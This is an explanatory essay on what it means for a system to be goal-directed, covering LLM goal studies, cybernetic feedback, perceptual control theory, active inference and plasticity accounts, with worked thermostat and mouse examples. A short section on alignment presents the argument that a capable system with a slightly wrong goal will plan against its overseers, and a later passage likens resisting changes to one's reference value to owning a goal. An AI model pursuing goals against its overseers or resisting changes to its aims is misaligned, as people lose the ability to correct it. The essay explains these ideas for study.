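# Goal-directedness: what it means to say that a system wants something, and how this is tested

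## What the question is, and the terms needed to ask it

Goal-directedness is the property of behaving so as to bring about a particular outcome. People often attribute it to each other and to most animals, and they describe machines in much the same words, saying that a chess program wants the centre or that a sat-nav is trying to get us onto the motorway. Philosophers, engineers, animal psychologists and, more recently, AI researchers have tried to say what would make such statements true and to build tests for it. Their tests sometimes conflict, partly because of real disagreement and partly because people use one word for several different questions.

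### Five systems

Five examples bring out most of the difficulties. The first is a ball released at the rim of a bowl, which rocks back and forth and comes to rest at the bottom whichever side it starts from. The second is a thermostat, which switches a heater on when the room falls below the set temperature and off when the room is warm enough. The third is a rat that presses a lever, after which a food pellet drops into its cage.

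The fourth example is a simulated mouse in a grid. The mouse starts in the centre, and a piece of cheese lies to the left or the right with equal probability. The mouse registers which side the cheese is on, then moves towards it or away from it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses this toy case throughout, and it is small enough that we can write down every number in it.

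The last is a language model (a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next) working through a task. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, had a model write code for two to four operations in a fixed order, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave another model a maze drawn in text characters and had it move one step at a time to a goal square.

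Do any of these want anything? Most people would say that the rat wants food and that the ball wants nothing. Ordinary speech is less clear about the cases in between. As Sen Sharma and colleagues point out, we might say that a thermostat is "trying" to hold a temperature, whether or not anything inside it corresponds to trying. We also say that water wants to find its level, though nobody takes that literally.

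Asking people directly does not settle the question either. Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026), in *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*, asked 66 Swedish-speaking volunteers whether today's robots have thoughts and intentions. About 71% said that robots lack them, 24% did not know, and 4.5% said that robots have them. Asked whether robots could have them in principle, about 52% said no and 18% said yes. The volunteers then worked through fifteen claims about thinking and the mind, and 60 of the 66 kept their earlier answer about robots in principle. This was a small pilot with a convenience sample, so the percentages deserve little weight. It is more interesting that the volunteers disagreed and that most did not change their minds about what is possible in principle.

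People's opinions also depend on how the machine is presented to them. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 American adults without a computing background to watch either no video or one of three short videos, which presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Everyone then rated how far language models possess 40 mental capacities, including the ability to have intentions. People who had seen the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups, and the effect appeared again in a second study with 604 people. Five minutes of video changed the ratings without telling people anything extra about how the models behave, so such ratings are weak evidence about the models.

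### Whether, which, and how strongly

The question "Does it want the cheese?" combines at least three questions: whether the system has a goal at all, which goal it has, and how strongly it is directed toward that goal. The technical literature divides roughly along these lines. MacDermott and colleagues measure the extent to which a system can be seen as pursuing a goal. They contrast this with inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer from behaviour the goal that would best explain it. Other researchers have tried to determine whether something is an agent.

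Identifying a system's goal is harder than it looks. Suppose the mouse reaches the cheese every time. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether it wants that particular piece or any cheese, whether it wants to eat the cheese now or claim it for later, and whether its goal is actually to avoid hunger. In a grid with one piece of cheese, a mouse with any of these goals would make the same moves.

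Arghal and colleagues found a real example of this when they put a key in their maze but no door for it to open. The language model still reached the goal square in about 99% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and three quarters of its suboptimal steps went towards the key. The hypothesis that its goal is the square predicts nearly everything it did, but doesn't explain why it went towards the key.

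A mouse that moves towards the cheese eight times in ten looks less strongly directed than one that does so every time, but it may just have a poor sense of smell. Arghal and colleagues point out that consistent failure in a language model may likewise come from a lack of ability and not from a lack of direction. Success and strength of direction are therefore separate quantities, and counting successes alone cannot distinguish them.

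We can also make progress on one question while another stays open. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that someone suspects of trying to influence its users' preferences, without a clear idea of the direction. Conversely, everybody can name the outcome a chess program's moves lead to, but people still argue over whether the program *has* a goal.

### Goals, functions and felt desires

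A function is what a part or a device is for. It comes from a designer or, in living things, from natural selection, and it does not depend on what the thing is doing at the moment. A thermostat in its box on a shop shelf is for regulating temperature, even though it is not doing anything. The lever in the rat's cage is for delivering pellets, but the lever is not directed toward anything. Behaviour can also be directed toward a target that the cage's builders never had in mind, such as tipping over the pellet dispenser. Such mismatches are a practical worry for trained AI systems, because engineers choose what a system is for and can only check afterwards what its behaviour is directed toward.

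A felt desire, such as the pang of hunger or the pleasure of getting what one wanted, is different again. People seem to judge it separately from the rest of the mind. Mind Hacks' *Intuitions about phenomenal consciousness* (2008) describes a study in which the philosopher Bryce Huebner told people about a robot that acts exactly like a human being. They were willing to say that it believes triangles have three sides, but not that it feels happy when it gets what it wants. For a related reason, Thellman and colleagues worded their questions around "thoughts and intentions", to keep experience out of them as far as possible.

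Philosophers disagree about whether desire requires feeling, and *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that on a wide range of accounts, systems built on language models can have desires. Goal-directedness, as defined at the start, is a weaker notion than desire, and a positive test for it need not be evidence that the system feels anything.

### Five terms, with the mouse as the example

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, a mouse's policy might be to move towards the cheese with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2, wherever the cheese is.

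A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. MacDermott and colleagues assign +1 to getting the cheese and −1 to missing it. Multiplying both numbers by ten, or adding three to both, would describe the same preference.

*Expected utility* is the average utility that a policy earns, with each outcome counted in proportion to its probability. For the mouse above it is

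0.8 × (+1) + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6.

A mouse that picks its direction at random earns 0 on average. One that always moves towards the cheese earns 1, the most any policy can earn, so its policy is *optimal*.

A *target* is the state, value or outcome toward which a system is said to be directed. A *disturbance* is an outside influence that would move the system, or some quantity, away from its target if nothing countered it. In a larger grid, for example, somebody might pick the mouse up halfway to the cheese and put it down three squares further away.

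In an *intervention*, an experimenter sets one variable from outside to see what else changes. For example, the experimenter puts the cheese on the left, instead of leaving its position to chance, and watches whether the mouse goes left.

Observation alone can't show that a mouse is following cheese. Suppose an observer sees the mouse and the cheese end up on the same side a hundred times in a row. The mouse may be following the cheese, or a keeper may be dropping cheese wherever the mouse is already heading. Moving the cheese by hand distinguishes the two cases, because in the second the mouse's direction won't change.

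Interventions are especially important here because "bringing about" an outcome is a causal notion. MacDermott and colleagues therefore define their measure on a causal model, a diagram of which variables affect which. They prove that under this measure a system has zero goal-directedness toward any outcome its decisions cannot affect.

### Looking at behaviour, or looking inside

Rajcic and Søgaard sort the existing tests into two kinds. Behavioural tests, one of the two, are based only on what a system does across a range of situations. MacDermott and colleagues' measure is a behavioural test. It rests on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system, whatever it is made of, when doing so helps us predict it.

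Structural tests (Rajcic and Søgaard call them "mechanistic") require something inside the system that represents the target and guides the action. Sen Sharma and colleagues, for instance, count an internal state of a language model as a goal only if it is present before the action starts, can lead to different actions in different surroundings, and lasts throughout the action.

The two kinds of test classify the five systems differently. The ball passes a crude behavioural test, such as "it ends in the same place from many starting points", but fails a structural test because nothing in the ball or the bowl represents the bottom. The thermostat is harder to exclude on structural grounds, because the setting on its dial represents a temperature and controls the switch. Whether the simulated mouse passes a structural test depends on its program. A single line of code that moves the mouse towards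 the smell can produce the same moves as an elaborate planner, and a behavioural test based only on those moves must classify both programs the same way.

A language model learns from human writing, in which people often say what they want, so it would produce sentences like "I'm trying to fix the bug" whether or not anything inside it corresponded to them. Some philosophers and computer scientists have therefore concluded that its behaviour should count as weaker evidence of wanting something than the same behaviour in an animal.

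Rajcic and Søgaard are sceptical of both kinds of test. Both require the tester to assume a list of well-specified goals beforehand, and the goals on that list can always be divided into more specific ones. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score measures only how well some formal model fits the system. Their examples seem to count more against identifying which goal a system has than against determining whether it has one. A mouse that crosses the grid for cheddar and ignores cream cheese is directed toward something, however one describes it.

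### Why alignment researchers wanted a definition

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, describes one of the field's central arguments, that very intelligent systems will make long-term plans to achieve their goals, so a system whose goal is even slightly wrong will end up working against us. This argument does not apply to advanced systems if they turn out not to be goal-directed in the relevant sense. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) uses "goal-directed" to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, and defends an argument, which Shah disputes, that advanced AI will tend to behave this way.

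Such a dispute is hard to settle with the definitions that were in circulation. The AI Alignment Forum's entry on *Goal-Directedness* explains it as "aiming at some goal", and a goal as a state of the world that an agent "tries to achieve". But aiming and trying are what need explaining, and the entry says that goal-directedness still needs formalising.

adamShimi (2020), in *Why You Should Care About Goal-Directedness*, collected the reasons for doing better. People who oversee an AI system during training would know what to check for. Theories that write goals as utility functions would gain some needed structure, and mathematical work on agency and optimisation would have a clearer notion to build on. The need has not gone away: Arghal and colleagues still found no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems in 2026.

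In 2021 Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman went through what alignment researchers and others had written about goal-directedness and drew out five conditions for a good definition:

- Goals must be a narrower class than utility functions in general. Any behaviour at all maximises *some* utility function, for example one that gives 1 to exactly what happened and 0 to everything else. By that standard the ball is a perfect maximiser.
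- The more goal-directed a system is, the more an explanation by its goal should beat a mechanical explanation, in accuracy or in effort.
- Goal-directedness should go with adapting to changes in the surroundings.
- It should go with looking further ahead.
- It should go with efficiency in pursuing the goal. The ability to reach the goal in the end matters only up to a minimum, below which no observer could tell what the goal was.

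They recorded these as other people's intuitions, without endorsing all of them, so that anyone proposing a new definition would have to respond to them. Some forum readers would instead have started by asking what property the arguments about AI risk depend on, and called that property goal-directedness.

The condition about looking ahead shows why the starting point matters. Shimi, Campolo and Collman found it almost only among alignment researchers, who worry about long-term plans. A psychologist will call a rat's lever press goal-directed even when the pellet is only two seconds away. The thermostat is a clearer example of a system that meets some conditions but not others. It compensates for an open window without help, and Dennett was willing to describe it in terms of beliefs and desires, but it does not look ahead at all.

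## Feedback loops that bring an observation to a target value

A thermostat compensates for an open window because it controls the heater according to the difference between the room's temperature and its setting. Engineers call this negative feedback. In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow proposed negative feedback as a scientific account of purpose. As a first definition, a system is goal-directed if it senses how far some quantity is from a target and acts to reduce the difference.

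### Purpose as a kind of behaviour

The proposal came out of work on anti-aircraft gunnery. As Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow had been trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. According to Malapi-Nelson's *Merging the Natural with the Artificial* (2015), a shell could take twenty seconds to reach the right height, and by then the aircraft would have flown about two miles. Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth then looked for what such machines have in common with animals and people.

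Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, classify behaviour from the outside, by how an object's output relates to its input. The object's material and internal structure play no part. They make a series of divisions, each within one half of the division before:

- **Active or passive.** In active behaviour the object itself supplies the energy for what it does. A thrown stone is passive, and so is a soaring bird, because the air supplies the energy.
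- **Purposeful or random.** An observer can interpret purposeful behaviour as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in some definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event.
- **With or without feedback.** With feedback, signals from the goal change the behaviour while it is going on. The word "teleological" is reserved for this class.
- **Predictive or not.** An amoeba simply follows the source it reacts to, but a cat runs towards the place where the mouse is going to be. The cat has to predict one path. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to predict two, the target's and the stone's, which makes it a second-order prediction.

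A clock is not purposeful by this standard. It has a purpose for its owner and moves in an orderly way, but its movement doesn't lead up to a final condition. A gun is similar, since somebody can just as well fire it at random. By contrast, Rosenblueth and colleagues call the behaviour of a torpedo that steers towards its target intrinsically purposeful.

Scientists distrusted the word "teleology" because it seemed to put causes after their effects, as if the future collision pulled the torpedo through the water. Feedback avoids this problem. The torpedo's current error turns the rudder, which changes the error a moment later, so the causes form a loop but each one still comes before its effect.

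The essay is less consistent about fast movements. A snake strikes at a frog too quickly for its eyes to correct the strike on the way, so Rosenblueth and colleagues class the strike as purposeful but without feedback. They also say that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. The two statements are compatible only if a signal from the goal before the movement starts counts as feedback, and by that standard any aimed shot would qualify. Moving the target halfway through separates the cases better than the essay's wording does. A guided torpedo turns to follow the target, while the snake hits the spot where the frog was. The same test would show that the machine in one of the essay's own examples, which is set up to run into a lamp but is insensitive to light, does not follow the lamp.

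The essay also discusses human movement. When we drink a glass of water, we decide to bring it to our mouth, but we don't choose which muscles to contract or in what order. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a brain region involved in coordination, can make the same decision, but their hand swings more and more widely as the glass approaches the mouth, until the water spills. A machine that overcorrects its errors swings in the same way. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in such movements. They offered this as an analogy and reported no measurements to test it.

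### The parts of a loop

*The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of Gary Cziko's book *The Things We Do* (2000), recommends taking the lid off a toilet tank to see a household feedback device. After a flush, the float drops with the water and opens a valve. Water comes in and lifts the float until the valve closes. Letting out even a little water starts the process, and changing the distance between the float and the valve changes the level at which the water stops rising. Ktesibios, a barber and mechanic in Alexandria, used much the same device to keep a steady flow in a water clock in the third century BC.

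We can take a heated room apart in the same way. The *sensor* is a thermometer, and its reading is the observation, y. The *reference value*, r, is the temperature on the dial. A comparator subtracts one from the other to get the *error*, r − y. The *output*, u, is the heat from the radiator, and the *environment* (the air, the walls and the windows) determines how much that heat warms the room. The weather is the *disturbance*. It is convenient to describe the weather by d, the temperature that the room would have without any heating, and to measure the heat by the number of degrees it adds. Then

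y = d + u.

An ordinary thermostat switches its heater fully on or off. The arithmetic is simpler for a heater whose output is proportional to the error:

u = G × (r − y).

G is the *loop gain*, the number of degrees of heating that the loop supplies for each degree of error. If we put the expression for u into the first equation, we get y = d + G·r − G·y. Collecting the terms with y on the left gives (1 + G)·y = G·r + d, and therefore

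y = (G·r + d) / (1 + G).

With the dial at 20 °C, a cold spell has the following effect at a high gain and at a low one.

| Loop gain | Unheated temperature | Room temperature | Heating supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 °C | 19.71 °C | 14.7 degrees |
| 50 | −5 °C | 19.51 °C | 24.5 degrees |
| 1 | 5 °C | 12.5 °C | 7.5 degrees |
| 1 | −5 °C | 7.5 °C | 12.5 degrees |

At a gain of 50, when the unheated temperature falls by ten degrees, the room cools by only a fifth of a degree, because the heating rises by nearly ten degrees to compensate. The action changes to keep the observation nearly constant. But if we raise the dial setting r by one degree, the room warms by 50/51 of a degree, or about 0.98. The room's temperature therefore depends almost entirely on the dial rather than the weather, so it makes sense to call the dial setting the target and the room temperature the *controlled variable*.

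Someone who recorded only the heating and the room temperature might wrongly conclude that the heater has no effect on the temperature, because the heating varies a great deal while the temperature stays nearly constant. If they also recorded the weather, the heating would appear to depend on it, even though the device never measures the weather. Both appearances result from the loop working well.

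The room never reaches 20 °C, because a proportional heater runs only when there is some error. A higher gain makes the remaining error smaller, but it also makes delays more likely to make the temperature unstable. Suppose the heater responds in full to the temperature one step ago, and can cool as well as heat. Any departure from the settled temperature is then multiplied by −G at each step. With G = 50, a departure of 0.1 degrees becomes 5 degrees in the opposite direction, then 250 degrees in the original direction. Engineers avoid this by making the correction more gradual. A system can therefore act on the error and still fail to control the temperature, as this heater does.

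### Taylor's objections

In October 1950, *Philosophy of Science* printed the philosopher Richard Taylor's criticism of the essay, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and a rejoinder by Taylor. In their reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener remarked that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their paper.

Some objections concern loose definitions. The 1943 essay counts any change in an object with respect to its surroundings as behaviour. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, notes that a perfectly still object would then "behave" whenever the things around it moved. He also points out that the essay never explains what sort of "correlation" an object has to reach with its goal. In the ordinary sense, any two mutually related things are correlated.

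A more damaging example is a torpedo that a ship tows on a wire fixed to the torpedo's nose. According to Malapi-Nelson, Taylor argued that this torpedo would also qualify as a teleological machine, because it would eventually reach the ship and the wire would correct any deviations on the way. However, the ship supplies the energy, so the torpedo's motion is passive under the first division of the 1943 classification. We can avoid this objection by giving the torpedo its own propeller and leaving the wire slack except when the torpedo veers off. The torpedo then supplies most of its own energy, and the wire still keeps it on course. To exclude this case, one has to say that something in the torpedo must sense the error and change the torpedo's output in response. That is a claim about internal structure, which the 1943 essay had meant to leave out.

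Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly relying on human purposes. A torpedo strikes a ship, explodes, makes a noise and sinks to the bottom. We call the strike its goal because we know that navies want torpedoes to hit ships. If the goal is whatever state results, every process has one, including the ball that comes to rest in the bowl.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor with the example of a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes them asking what important difference it makes to the analysis whether a person or suitable sensors and controls guide the car. Malapi-Nelson adds that they thought some of Taylor's points merely verbal and others not worth answering, and describes Taylor as relying on an outdated, Newtonian picture of causes.

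The car example is a good answer to anyone who would refuse to call a machine purposeful simply because it is a machine. If pursuit is our evidence that a driver has a purpose, the same pursuit is evidence that the car has one. The example is less helpful for identifying the goal. We are told at the outset that the car is trying to run the man down, but an observer who saw only the chase couldn't rule out that the car was meant to stay close behind him.

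The 1943 definition also does not cover searches for things that do not exist. Somebody may search the house all afternoon for a letter that burned years ago. The search is plainly purposeful, but there is no letter with which the searcher could reach a final "correlation". The loop equation suggests a partial repair, because it places the reference value inside the device. A torpedo set to home in on a certain engine sound can therefore search an empty sea for it. Its target is then a particular sensor reading, whether or not anything in the sea could produce that reading.

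With this repair, a decoy that makes the right sound would satisfy the torpedo's target just as well as a ship, whereas the person looking for the letter would not be satisfied with a good forgery. Taylor's own account, given in his rejoinder, avoids this problem by explaining purposes through beliefs and desires. He used both words broadly. For example, a man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. Because beliefs can be false, the account can explain why people search for things that aren't there. But applying it to a torpedo or a rat first requires explaining what it would mean for either to believe or desire something.

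### Controlling what one perceives

In his 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception*, the engineer and psychologist William Powers argued that organisms control their perceptions, meaning the signals that come from their senses, and that they act in whatever way keeps those signals at their reference values. This view is known as perceptual control theory.

Suppose a lamp next to the thermometer in the heated room makes it always read five degrees too high. With d at 5 °C and a gain of 50, the room settles at 14.8 °C and the thermometer reads 19.8 °C. The loop has kept the reading near its reference value, but the room is cold. The room temperature was the controlled variable only as long as the reading was accurate.

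Powers connected loops in layers. The output of a higher loop sets the reference value of a lower loop rather than moving a muscle directly. A driver who wants to arrive by six compares her expected arrival time with six o'clock, and the difference changes her intended speed. A lower loop compares that intended speed with the speed she perceives and changes how hard she means to press the pedal. Further down, loops in her leg adjust the tension in the muscles. If the road starts to climb, she presses the pedal harder while her intended speed stays the same. If she learns that she can arrive at seven, her intended speed changes. This arrangement gives a mechanism for the 1943 essay's observation that we choose to lift a glass, not to contract certain muscles.

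Powers saw the theory as a middle way between two schools. In Powers's (1978) account, B. F. Skinner held that outside forces acting on a mechanism make it seem alive, while Abraham Maslow held that people whose basic needs are satisfied go on to act from higher motivations. A control loop is purely a mechanism, but it has an inner purpose, which is its reference value.

#### Testing for a controlled variable

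The theory comes with a procedure for finding out what a system controls, and the procedure goes some way towards answering Taylor's question about how to identify a goal:

1. Guess a variable that the system may be controlling.
2. Choose a disturbance, and work out how much it would change that variable if the system did nothing about it.
3. Apply the disturbance and measure the change. If the variable changes as much as expected, the guess was wrong.
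4. If it changes much less, check that the system's own output is what opposes the disturbance, and that the opposition stops when the system can no longer sense the variable.
5. Revise the guess and repeat, until no other candidate resists disturbances better.

In the heated room, the thermometer reading is a better candidate for what the device keeps constant than the heating or the room temperature. During a cold spell, the heating rises from 14.7 to 24.5 degrees, so it is not being kept constant. The room temperature falls by only 0.2 degrees, when we would expect a fall of 10 degrees if the device did not control it. But when somebody brings in the lamp, the room cools by almost five degrees while the thermometer reading barely changes.

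We need the fourth step because things can resist a disturbance without a feedback loop. A boulder hardly moves when we push it because it is heavy, and it has no output that changes in response. The ball in the bowl rolls back to the bottom when we push it, but it has no sensor to block.

Researchers have mostly applied the idea to people at computer screens. In an experiment that the psychologist Richard Marken published in 1980, people moved a handle to keep a cursor in place while a disturbance pushed it around. Marken used the same disturbance twice. The handle moved in nearly the same way both times, but the small movements of the cursor had little in common. The hand movements mirrored the disturbance, which people could see only through its effect on the cursor. If the cursor's movements had triggered the hand movements one by one, similar hand movements should have followed similar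 cursor movements.

A calculation shows how large the effect of such control is. The cursor's position is the sum of the handle's position and the disturbance. Suppose that each of these has a variance (a measure of how widely something varies) of 100. If the handle moved independently of the disturbance, the two variances would add up, and the cursor's variance would be 200. If the handle mirrors the disturbance with a correlation of −0.99, the cursor's variance is

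100 + 100 − 2 × 0.99 × 100 = 2,

or one hundredth of what we would expect without control.

Marken also turned the test into a demonstration of what he called mind reading. Several figures on a screen all move when the person moves the mouse, and each is also pushed by a separate disturbance. The person secretly chooses one figure to control. An onlooker sees all of them wander, but a program can identify the chosen figure by comparing how strongly each disturbance affects its own figure. The chosen figure's disturbance has by far the weakest effect because the person is cancelling it. With the numbers above, a figure that she holds still would have a variance of 2 and each of the others a variance of 200.

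This improves on "may be interpreted as directed to a goal", because the guess can turn out to be wrong. But the test still starts from a guess, and it cannot distinguish two variables that change together under every disturbance the experimenter has tried. An experimenter who hadn't thought of the lamp would not have distinguished the room from the thermometer. The test also works best when a system corrects errors continuously, and is much harder to apply to somebody saving for a house, whose target is years away and whose actions today have little measurable effect on it.

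#### How psychologists have received the theory

Powers complained in 1978 that the revolution cybernetics was supposed to bring to psychology had not happened, and it still had not happened when he died in 2013. Even a supporter, in an endorsement printed in Marken's *Doing Research on Purpose*, describes his theory as still on a journey into the mainstream. The disputed claim is that *all* behaviour is the control of perception. Feedback itself is not controversial, and physiologists and students of movement use it all the time.

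Albert Bandura and Edwin Locke objected to control theory in 2003 on the grounds that people often create discrepancies on purpose, as when a runner who can cover ten kilometres in fifty minutes decides to aim for forty-eight. A device that only reduces errors would have stayed at fifty. Defenders of control theory reply that a higher loop has reset the lower one's reference value. Perhaps the runner is controlling how much she feels she is improving. This reply works if we can identify the higher variable independently, by disturbing it and seeing whether she compensates. If a theorist simply postulates a new higher loop whenever somebody adopts a new goal, the theory explains nothing, because it would fit any behaviour.

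### Whose reference value is it?

*The Things We Do* explains that a human operator supplies the goal for a car's cruise control or a room thermostat, and that a signal sent to the comparator represents this goal. One could conclude that the goal belongs to the operator and that the device is only an instrument. Rosenblueth and colleagues called a torpedo's purpose "intrinsic", although somebody in a navy chose what it would steer towards.

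Where a reference value came from is a poor test of whether it is the system's own, because organisms did not choose all of theirs either. A healthy human body keeps itself at about 37 °C, a value nobody chose. During a fever the body's reference value rises, so a person at 38 °C may shiver and ask for another blanket. The person has no more control over this change than a thermostat has when somebody turns its dial. The same is true of Powers's layers of loops, because each loop receives its reference value from the loop above, and at the top he placed a set of basic values that organisms inherit.

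A more informative test is to change the reference value. If a guest turns an ordinary thermostat down from 20 °C to 15 °C, the loop brings the room to 15 °C. Nothing in the device turns the dial back, so the room temperature is a controlled variable but the setting is not. If a central computer checks every dial in the building each night and returns it to 20 °C, the setting is also a controlled variable for the system as a whole, and the guest's change is a disturbance.

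This gives "the device's own goal" a testable meaning and makes ownership a matter of degree. People, for example, resist attempts to change some of their aims and are easily talked out of others. It doesn't capture everything we might mean by the phrase. Somebody also gave the computer its instruction to keep the dials at 20 °C, and it may not matter to the computer whether the building is warm. But for the definition in this section, it is enough that a reference value is operating in the device now, whoever put it there, so a thermostat is directed toward the set-point its user supplies. Whether the thermostat also believes anything about the room is a separate question.

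### Targets as probability distributions

A single number is a crude way to describe what most organisms aim for. We put up with a chilly room now and then, and we sometimes act mainly to find something out. Active inference, a theory of perception and action that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues have developed, replaces the reference value with a probability distribution over observations. Observations with a high probability are the ones that the agent prefers. The agent also has a forecast of what it will observe if it takes a given course of action, and it chooses among courses of action by a quantity called *expected free energy*:

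G(π) = − E[ ln p(o | C) ] − E[ D( q(s | o, π) ‖ q(s | π) ) ].

This G is unrelated to the loop gain, and the agent favours courses of action for which it is low. The symbol π stands for a course of action, which researchers in active inference call a policy, though it is usually a planned sequence of actions and not a rule for every situation. The observation is o, and s is the state of the world, which the agent may not be able to see directly. C stands for the agent's preferences, so p(o | C) is the target distribution, while q is the agent's forecast. E is the average over the observations the agent expects if it follows π, and D measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

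The average in the first term is high when the agent expects to observe what it prefers. We can work it out for a cold evening. Suppose that the preferences are 0.8 for warm and 0.2 for cold. Heating will make the room warm with probability 0.9, and without heating the probability is 0.2. The average log preference is then

heating: 0.9 × ln 0.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 = −0.36

not heating: 0.2 × ln 0.8 + 0.8 × ln 0.2 = −1.33.

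Heating has the higher score. The formula's minus sign turns the scores into contributions to G of 0.36 for heating and 1.33 for the other option, so on this term alone the agent will heat the room.

The second term measures how much the agent expects to learn about the state of the world. If two switches are equally likely to control the heater and a label shows which one does, reading the label lowers G by ln 2, or about 0.69, even though it does not warm the room. A simple feedback loop has no equivalent of gathering information before acting.

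Together, the two terms can make the agent prefer a less reliable heater. Suppose that the thermometer shows exactly whether the room is warm, so that the agent learns the state from its reading. The information term then equals the uncertainty of the forecast, which is 0.33 for heating and 0.50 for not heating. G is 0.04 for heating and 0.83 for not heating, so the agent still heats. Now suppose that a better heater makes the room warm with certainty. The agent has nothing left to learn from the thermometer, so G is −ln 0.8, or 0.22, and the agent prefers the heater that fails one time in ten. This happens because preferences of 0.8 and 0.2, taken literally, describe an agent whose target is to be cold one evening in five. If the modeller writes 0.99 and 0.01 instead, the agent prefers the reliable heater, for which G is 0.01, compared with 0.14 for the other. A target distribution therefore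 specifies how often each outcome should occur as well as which outcomes are preferred, and a modeller can easily specify frequencies that nobody intended.

#### The dark room

Active inference rests on a more general principle that organisms act to keep their observations unsurprising. An observation is surprising, in the technical sense, when the agent's model gives it a low probability. Critics soon objected that the least surprising place imaginable is a dark, silent room where nothing happens, and asked why organisms don't find one and stay there.

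Friston answered this in 2012 with Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark. Surprise depends on what the organism's model leads it to expect, and animals like us have models in which we eat, move about and meet others. A person who stayed in the dark room would soon be in a state highly improbable for a human, such as starving. Likewise, the agent in the cold evening example can predict every observation perfectly if the room is certain to stay cold, but its average log preference is then ln 0.2, or −1.61, which is even worse than −1.33.

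In 2020, Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone argued that the reply saves the theory by making it too flexible. If people avoid dark rooms because they expect not to be in them, we can also say that people give to charity because they expect to give, and dance because they expect to dance. Anil Seth and colleagues responded that the information term matters here, since an agent that values learning will leave a room where there is nothing to learn.

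The reply about information is the stronger one, because it predicts exploration without a special preference for it.

Active inference still relies on the modeller to supply preferences for food, warmth and company. As with utility functions, the modeller can always find a set of preferences that makes the observed behaviour the best choice. We therefore learn something about an animal from an active inference model only if the modeller first sets the preferences using some evidence and then predicts behaviour in a new situation.

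#### Expecting and wanting

Friston and others often call the target distribution a set of prior beliefs, so a person who likes to be warm "expects" to be warm. Some philosophers and psychologists object that this erases the difference between belief and desire. Someone who spends the winter in an unheated cabin expects to wake up cold but still wants to be warm. Daniel Yon, Cecilia Heyes and Clare Press argued in 2020 that theories built on expectations alone leave important parts of thought and behaviour unexplained.

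Ryan Smith, Maxwell Ramstead and Alex Kiefer replied in 2022 that the objection confuses two senses of "belief". In the mathematics, a belief is any probability distribution in the model. Some of these distributions play the role of beliefs in everyday psychology, and others play the role of desires.

In the cold evening example, the agent forecasts a 0.2 chance of warmth without heating, and its preference for warmth is 0.8. A broken radiator would change the forecast but not the preference. This supports treating the forecast as a belief and the preference as a desire, because we expect beliefs and desires to differ in this way (philosophers call the contrast "direction of fit"). The objection that such preferences are only expectations has more force against models in which the agent learns its preferences from whatever it observes most often. After a long enough winter in the cabin, such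 an agent would come to prefer the cold, and its modeller would need a further reason to call that preference a desire rather than a habit of expecting cold.

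## Reaching the same end from different starts and past obstacles

Feedback loops and active inference both explain goal-directedness by a mechanism. In the 1950s, several philosophers and biologists instead tried to define it by a pattern of behaviour, so that any mechanism that produced the pattern would count. A homing missile, for example, can reach an aircraft from many launch points, and if a gust pushes it off course, it turns back towards the aircraft. The ability to reach an end from different starts or by different routes is called *plasticity*, and the tendency to return towards that end after a disturbance is called *persistence*.

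### Three attempts at an exact definition

In *Scientific Explanation* (1953), the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite started from chains of causes, in which a system's initial state and the conditions around it determine what happens next. For a given initial state and goal, he used the term *variancy* for the collection of every set of surrounding conditions under which the chain ends in that goal. Behaviour is plastic with respect to the goal if its variancy has more than one member.

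Suppose an aircraft could take any of a hundred flight paths, and a guided missile would hit it on eighty of them. An unguided rocket fired in the same direction would hit it on two. Both technically meet the definition of plastic, but the missile's variancy is forty times as large. Braithwaite counted circumstances rather than routes, so a missile that took the same path to a parked aircraft through many different winds would also be plastic.

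A large variancy doesn't show that the missile adjusts to anything. A bomb with a big enough blast might also destroy the aircraft on eighty of the hundred paths. Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) had already proposed a definition that excludes the bomb, because it requires the system's response to match the circumstances. Let C be an earlier circumstance, R the system's response, E the state of the surroundings at the moment of the response, and G a later outcome. R and E are *directively correlated* with respect to G if, within some range:

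- a change in C would change both R and E;
- every pair of R and E that results from some value of C brings about G;
- mismatched pairs, with R from one value of C and E from another, do not bring about G.

For the missile, C is the aircraft's bearing when the missile detects it, E and R are the aircraft's bearing and the missile's heading a second later, and G is a hit. Suppose the aircraft can be at 10, 20 or 30 degrees, and the missile takes the matching heading. Of the nine possible pairs of bearing and heading, three lead to a hit, and the missile always produces one of those three. The bomb doesn't meet the definition, because it goes off in the same way wherever the aircraft is.

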